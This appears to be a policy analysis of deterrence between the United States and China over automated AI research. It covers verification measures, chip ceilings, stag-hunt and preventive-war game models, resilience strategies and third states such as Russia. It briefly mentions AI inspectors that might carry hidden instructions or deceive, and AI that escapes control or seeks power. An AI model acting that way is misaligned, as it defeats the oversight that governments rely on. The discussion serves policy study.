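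Of the available measures, location checks are the least intrusive for the company being watched, since they reveal no code or research plans. They are also simpler than the mechanisms Patell and Guest discuss for stopping chips from running dangerous systems, which might take several years to develop. But to use them with each other, the United States and China would still have to agree on who runs the servers and which chips must respond to them.

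Inspectors inside a company could learn much more. METR has already worked inside Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. So by late 2026 outsiders could already inspect a company that wanted them to.

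Inspection by a rival would be much harder. Anthropic invited METR in, controlled what it could publish, and halfway through dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other research. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Chinese inspectors could not accept such terms, because they would need to report what they found to Beijing. Anthropic withheld the most informative evidence because it could help competitors, so it would be very unlikely to show it to a foreign government.

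AI inspectors might solve this problem. Two governments could agree on an AI system that reads a company's code and records, reports only whether a recursion is under way, and is then erased, so that neither side learns the other's methods. Anthropic's use of Claude to rate thousands of research tasks suggests that AI can already do some of the reading. But to trust the inspector, both governments would have to rule out hidden instructions and deception. They would also need proof that the company had handed over all its records. Arnold notes that *Superintelligence Strategy* itself expects AI-assisted verification to help in "the far future". AI inspection is the least ready of the three measures, though perhaps the most necessary in a dispute over automated research.

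### The case for an earlier line

MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can watch both more easily than research, and a limit on the number of chips is easy to state. Breakout would also take longer, because a state that had stayed below the limit would first have to obtain chips and build data centres. An ordinary data centre takes at least a year and a half to build.

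Cotra's rough model suggests that limiting chips would still slow AI progress, even though METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. She treats research labour and the chips used for experiments as equally important, so that progress in algorithms depends on the square root of each. With the same number of chips, ten times as much labour makes this progress only about 3.2 times as fast. By the same formula, taking away three-quarters of the experimental chips would halve the rate. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a ceiling on chips would limit labour too.

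Better algorithms would gradually make the ceiling less effective. Suppose governments set it at a tenth of the computing power that superintelligence would need with present methods. If new methods halve the requirement every year, the margin lasts about 3.3 years, and if research goes twice as fast, it lasts less than two. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly says of sabotage that rivals can probably see each other's projects well as long as training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

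An early line also requires the rival to give up much more. A threat against recursion alone lets a state pursue a slower project, and in the earlier example a 51% chance of successful sabotage was enough to deter it. If the line rules out the slower project too, and stopping is worth nothing to the state, the required chance returns to 91%. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of the benefits of AI, but a government that wants only to stop a rival from racing ahead may be unwilling to accept that delay.

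The largest American projects would already be above any low ceiling. Demanding that their owners shut down data centres would be compellence, which is harder than deterrence. A ceiling just above the present level would only require the owners to stop expanding. But they would keep all their chips, and nobody knows whether those are enough for a recursion.

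## When threats steady a rivalry and when they unsettle it

A threat of sabotage could persuade a rival to slow its AI research, or convince it that an attack is coming and that it should strike first. Strategists therefore consider two kinds of stability. A rivalry has *crisis stability* when neither side would gain by striking first, even if war looks possible, and *arms-race stability* when neither would gain much by building faster, so neither has to rush to keep up.

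Submarines helped crisis stability in the Cold War, because a state whose missiles were safe at sea did not have to rush to launch them. Bombers on an open airfield had the opposite effect, since they were useful only if they took off before enemy missiles arrived. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped arms-race stability by limiting missile defenses. If one side had built such defenses, the other would have built more missiles to get through them.

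A rivalry can be stable in the sense that neither side has a reason to attack, or in the sense that neither is racing to build AI, and it can have one kind of stability without the other. The United States and China could build AI as fast as possible without either having a reason to attack. Supporters of MAIM hope to slow the race by leaving each side's projects open to attack, which may make a crisis more dangerous. MAIM's main critics would protect the projects, which could make a crisis safer but would do little to slow the race.

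### A game of waiting and striking

Suppose two states each have an AI project the other could wreck. In a crisis, each must decide whether to wait or strike without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state, and the other's are the same.

| | The other state waits | The other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 0 | −60 |
| **It strikes** | −20 | −40 |

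A state that strikes first loses 20, because even a successful attacker loses trade and faces some retaliation. A state that waits while the other strikes loses 60. If both strike, each weakens the other's attack and loses 40.

Let r be the probability that the other state strikes. Waiting is worth −60r, and striking is worth −20(1 − r) − 40r, or −20 − 20r, so striking is better if r is above 0.5. Each state therefore does what it expects the other to do, and two states that expect an attack will both attack, even though both would prefer peace.

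Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the decision to use nuclear weapons under mutual assured destruction has this structure, given a few assumptions. Babic and Wong (2026) also see the AI rivalry between the United States and China as a stag hunt, and warn that overestimating the other side's threat could start an escalatory spiral. In the example, a state that estimates r at 0.4 waits. If a false report raises its estimate to 0.55, it attacks a rival that had not planned to strike.

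Better protection makes a state less quick to strike. If backups and spare equipment reduce the loss from an attack to 45, striking is worthwhile only if r is above 0.8.

Falling behind has the opposite effect. Suppose one state is falling behind its rival in AI and expects to end up with −30 even if both wait. Waiting is now worth −30 − 30r to the weaker state, which is worse than striking at every value of r. The stronger state would still prefer peace, but it can see the attack coming, so it strikes too and loses 40 instead of 60. Both end up with −40, and even the weaker state would have done better if both had waited.

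### Threats that restrain and threats that alarm

Political scientist Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes two ways misjudgment can lead to war. In the *deterrence model*, an expansionist state attacks because it doubts that others will fight. Concessions make an attack more likely by confirming that doubt, while firm threats might prevent it. In the *spiral model*, two states that mainly want safety exaggerate each other's hostility. When one makes threats to protect itself, the other takes them as proof of aggression and responds with its own, which leaves both less safe.

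According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, governments in both the spiral model and the deterrence model choose a policy that leads to war because they wrongly expect it to make the other side comply. But the models assume opposite misperceptions, so the right policy in one can be disastrous in the other. In a later article, *War and Misperception*, Jervis connects the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second.

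In the strike game, the same threat can prevent an attack or provoke one. An expansionist government that thinks its victim will not hit back expects to gain 20 from an attack. A credible threat of retaliation turns that gain into a loss of 20, so the government waits. A fearful government that puts r at 0.4 would wait even without the threat. But if the threat comes with visible preparations for an attack, its estimate of r may rise above 0.5, which would lead it to attack.

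If American officials saw China speeding up its AI research, they would have to judge why. A threat of sabotage might make Beijing hesitate if it hoped to dominate its rivals, but if it was hurrying because it feared American superintelligence, the threat would confirm that fear and encourage it to hide the work. The research might look the same from Washington in either case, and Rosato's doubts about whether states can read each other's intentions apply here.

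Chinese statements give some evidence, though not much, of whether the government is fearful or expansionist. The November essay in Qiushi warns of AI that nobody controls and calls for cooperation, which fits a fearful government better. But an expansionist government might publish the same essay, so officials would learn more by deciding in advance what would change their minds. If they would take either a refusal or an acceptance of inspections as proof of hostility, their view does not depend on what China does.

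A government that cannot tell the two cases apart should prefer threats that are harmless to a rival with no wish to dominate, such as a promise to retaliate if the rival attacks a data centre. Threatening to attack a data centre because of the research inside it is not harmless to such a rival, since a fearful government may think it needs that research to be safe. Moving the forces needed for such an attack into position makes the threat more credible but also more alarming. Jervis warns that leaders who come to see war as inevitable may see striking first as the only way to limit the destruction.

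### Why a state that is losing ground may attack

A state that is falling behind could in principle accept a deal instead of attacking. In the strike game, the stronger state loses 40 in a war, so it should be willing to concede a lot to avoid one. It could slow down or share some of its AI.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why a rising state may be unable to buy off a declining rival. While the rival is still strong enough to fight, the rising state must promise it a large enough share of future benefits. Once the rising state has become stronger, it may want to break that promise, and it will if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The declining state foresees this and fights while it still can, so the bargain fails even though both sides understand the situation perfectly.

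Suppose two states will divide benefits worth 100 this year and 300 in later years. If the declining state fights now, it can expect to win half of everything, or 200, minus 20 for losses from the war, leaving 180. If it waits, the rising state will be strong enough to leave it only a tenth of the later benefits, or 30. Even if the rising state gave it all of this year's benefits, the declining state would end up with only 130, so it fights.

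If power shifted more slowly, the declining state might still claim 40% of the later benefits, which would be worth 120. Any payment above 60 this year would then keep the peace. The danger depends on how much bargaining power the state expects to lose before it can respond.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) put it, a state whose enemy would benefit from striking first must either strike or let the enemy take that advantage, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. A state with a vulnerable AI project could therefore face two such shifts, one over several months if its rival's research accelerated and one overnight if the rival attacked.

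Few peacetime events shift power quickly enough to cause this problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* names acquiring nuclear weapons as one of the easiest ways to do it. Because China has had the bomb since 1964, the article uses this point to allay fears of an American preventive war against China. AI could revive those fears by giving either country a second chance to become much stronger in a short time. In an earlier example, a lead of seven months grew to almost six years because one side's research became ten times faster.

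An article in Lawfare uses the same reasoning to reach the hopeful conclusion that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because the balance of power survives if both superpowers obtain transformative AI at about the same time. Powell's argument supports this, since neither side in a truce between equals has to trust a much stronger partner. But in a close race both sides can also hope to win, and a small secret breakthrough could decide the outcome.

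### Should AI projects be hard to attack?

MAIM depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call the "relative ease of sabotaging" a dangerous AI project, but in the strike game, having a project that is easy to sabotage also makes waiting dangerous. The more damage the sabotage could do, the more the threatened state risks by letting its rival make the next move.

One argument against hardening is that it would remove the milder forms of sabotage and leave only missiles. Another is that the world may need a way to stop a project from outside if its owner loses control of the AI or ignores the danger. A third is that hardening would give a rival a reason to attack during construction if it expected to lose its last means of interference once the site was finished. An underground data centre takes more than three years to build, as the debate over protecting Gulf sites showed.

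Mazarr, who thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, proposes an alternative called *Resilient Equilibrium*. It is meant to recreate the condition that made a large nuclear attack futile, which was that the victim could always retaliate. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind.

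The proposal centres on resilience. The United States would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, and actively defend it against hackers and physical attack. It would also prepare the rest of society through better cybersecurity, training and disaster recovery. The aim is to keep so many ways to retaliate that no rival could expect to escape retaliation for an attack, even one made possible by superintelligence.

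Mazarr's plan makes most sense if he is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He expects many advantages to take years to have a practical effect, because scientists must test discoveries and factories must make products. He is more worried about a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent most of these.

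After Mazarr's essay appeared, METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. This makes a sudden shift harder to dismiss, though it does not refute his argument, since faster research is not the same as usable military power. Mazarr accepts that governments might behave differently if they saw a single threshold that threatened them with strategic defeat.

His plan also contains a tension, because it asks the United States to hide parts of its AI infrastructure while offering China more transparency and learning as much as possible about Chinese projects that might also be hidden. If both countries followed the advice about concealment, each would know less about the other. Dispersing equipment openly and keeping protected backups would cause less suspicion than hiding equipment, and might provide much of the same security.

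Frelinger and Mueller's *AGI Rideout* strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, also draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, and to keep as many long-term options as possible. They do not propose to win the race to human-level AI or to slow it down. The country would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons.

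Those countermeasures matter because protecting data centres does not help a state that expects to lose the race. In the strike game, when waiting is worth −30, striking is still better at every value of r even if the loss from an attack falls from 60 to 45. But if countermeasures also make falling behind less dangerous, so that waiting is worth −10, the state strikes only if r is above about 0.67.

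Protecting the leader's project can also help by making an attack on it pointless. Suppose that waiting is again worth −30 to the weaker state and that it would lose 60 if attacked, but striking first now leaves it with −35 instead of −20 because the leader's project would survive. It would then attack only if r were above 0.2. But the weaker state would also lose its means of restraining the leader, so its fear of the future may grow.

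The dispute is over which danger is greater. If a recursion could quickly produce an AI that nobody controls, other countries would want to be able to interrupt it, and heavily protected projects would frighten them. If AI advances more gradually, the greater danger is a war over ambiguous evidence, and resilience is the better policy. Governments might partly address both dangers by storing model weights and spare equipment safely while leaving the largest training sites unhardened. A rival could then delay a recursion but not wipe out the owner's AI industry. This would give rivals less power to stop a project than MAIM's supporters want, but also less reason to attack.

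### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which AGI (AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks) might lead to a preventive attack. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

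In the usual argument for MAIM, China attacks an American project that is about to pull ahead. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests that governments should worry more about an American attack on a Chinese project that is about to catch up, or a Chinese attack on an American one if China gets AGI first. A state that already has AGI would know what the technology could do, and might have better weapons and defences. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on much less certain evidence, against a rival that was already ahead.

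Their framework has four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes from the revised version of the study:

1. What kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect.
2. How effective the various preventive strategies would be.
3. How much those strategies would cost.
4. Whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable.

An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments: telling officials how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack.

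MAIM faces a version of this dilemma. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM can work only if the main governments already believe advanced AI is so dangerous, or so powerful, that a rival would risk a war to stop it. But on Burdette and Demelash's account, the belief in AI's power is what makes a preventive attack most likely. Officials therefore have to be worried enough to mean the threat, but not so worried that they attack preventively.

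RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, finds that uncertainty about AI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or close the danger is. The American debate over China's first nuclear bomb followed the second pattern, since officials who had feared the test for years eventually let it happen.

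Researchers also use exercises to study how officials might respond to such a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which participants advise the American president. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. A simulated national security adviser then leads a discussion of how to respond, and participants receive news about an American AI company in a second turn.

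Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a strategy game whose players represent governments and technology companies. In the game, governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

This behaviour fits the strike game better than it fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that preserving a monopoly is the more likely motive. But players do not have to live with the consequences of a war, and a game about the race to AGI keeps their attention almost entirely on that race. The game is better evidence that fear of falling behind can push people towards using force than of how often real governments would use it.

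### Threats compared with an open race

Even a dangerous system of threats might be safer than an open race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the two, starting from the common view that racing is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does best by defecting, here by racing, whatever the other does. If neither state races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

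They lower two of these payoffs. The payoff when both race drops from 2 to 1, because haste increases the risk of catastrophe. The lone racer's payoff drops from 4 to 3, because AGI may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. Competitors might steal the model, sabotage the project or stay close enough behind to defend themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But under their payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government might race anyway. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters. They rest much of their case, though, on each state's ability to influence what the other does. By racing, a state may convince its rival that it must race too.

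A threat of sabotage could make holding back the better choice. If it reduced the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2, a state would do better by holding back as long as it thought its rival was less than 50% likely to race. The threat would turn the race into a stag hunt, in which restraint is worthwhile if each side expects it from the other. This is the best argument that MAIM could improve arms-race stability.

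The effect on nuclear danger is harder to judge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an open race could lead to AI that locates missiles and submarines, autonomous weapons that attack command systems, and military decisions so fast that leaders have no time to use a hotline. Under threats of sabotage, a government could wrongly decide that a data centre is training the most advanced AI yet and fire missiles at it. They do not say which course carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and nobody has the evidence to settle the question.

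They are also unsure whether deterrence would make AI itself safer. It would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems. But states threatening each other might build AI to prevail over an adversary, which could encourage the AI to seek power. Deterrence would probably be temporary in any case, as algorithms and chips improve.

Other game-theoretic models lead to conflicting conclusions. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated encounters and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that does not do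 what its developers intended. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each state.

Models like these show which beliefs matter, but not which game the two countries are playing, because that depends on payoffs the modeller chooses. A government has a reason to sabotage its rival and keep going if it thinks the winner of the race will be safe, but it has much less to gain from winning if it thinks an uncontrolled AI would destroy the winner too. Qiushi's warnings about loss of control are therefore encouraging if China's leaders share them.

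### States that cannot compete

Most of these models have only two players. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but no AI company near the frontier, so it could lose the race whether the United States or China won. A joint slowdown would give Russia more time but no way to catch up. If Washington and Beijing agreed to share advanced AI with each other, Russia might face two much stronger powers instead of one.

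MAIM offers little influence over a country with no frontier AI project. The United States can seek restraint from China by threatening to sabotage a Chinese recursion, but a country without a frontier project has nothing comparable to lose. Deterring a Russian attack on American or Chinese data centres would require threatening punishment. That threat is credible, since either country could retaliate severely, but it may not be enough if Russian leaders expect to lose their independence anyway. In the strike game, Russia would be in the position of the state for which waiting is worth −30.

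Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about a Russian preventive war follows from this position. Russia would probably try sabotage and theft first, since they are cheaper and easier to deny than war, but protecting American projects against China could close off those safer options. Washington should therefore consider what Russia would do next, though this doesn't mean it should leave its projects exposed to Russia.

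A third state also makes the other two less sure of each other. Suppose the United States sees a 30% chance of an attack from China and, independently, a 30% chance of one from Russia. The chance that at least one of them attacks is 51%, which gives American leaders more reason to be nervous. The threshold of 0.5 in the strike game no longer applies, however, because striking China would not remove the danger from Russia. After sabotage, American leaders might also blame the wrong country.

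Assurance may do more than threats to keep such a state from acting. The leading powers could promise it a share of the economic benefits and respect for its sovereignty, and let it join inspections so it would not have to rely on spies. But Powell's problem is worse for Russia than for China, because Russia would have no comparable AI to enforce the promise later. Its nuclear weapons would be its main protection, and any sign that AI could locate or disable them would make the promise worth much less.

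### Conditions that make threats safer or more dangerous

| Condition | Tends to steady the rivalry | Tends to unsettle it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the power shift | Power shifts slowly enough for the weaker state to keep bargaining | One state expects to fall far behind within months | Strong in theory, from Powell; for AI it rests on forecasts and data from one company |
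| Visibility | Each side can see that the other is not running a recursion | Projects are hidden, or spies misread ordinary research | Moderate: Debs and Monteiro's model and the 2003 Iraq war |
| Vulnerability | Protected projects reduce the fear of an attack, while exposed ones may discourage reckless research | Exposed projects invite a first strike, and a rival may attack before protection is complete | Weak: models and Cold War comparisons that point both ways |
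| Assurance | A state that holds back expects to be safe | A state expects domination or attack even if it complies | Moderate: nuclear case studies and one survey experiment |
| Number of players | Two powers can negotiate and identify an attacker | A third state has little to gain from their bargain and may strike or sabotage either | Weak: mainly reasoning, with some support from models of attribution |
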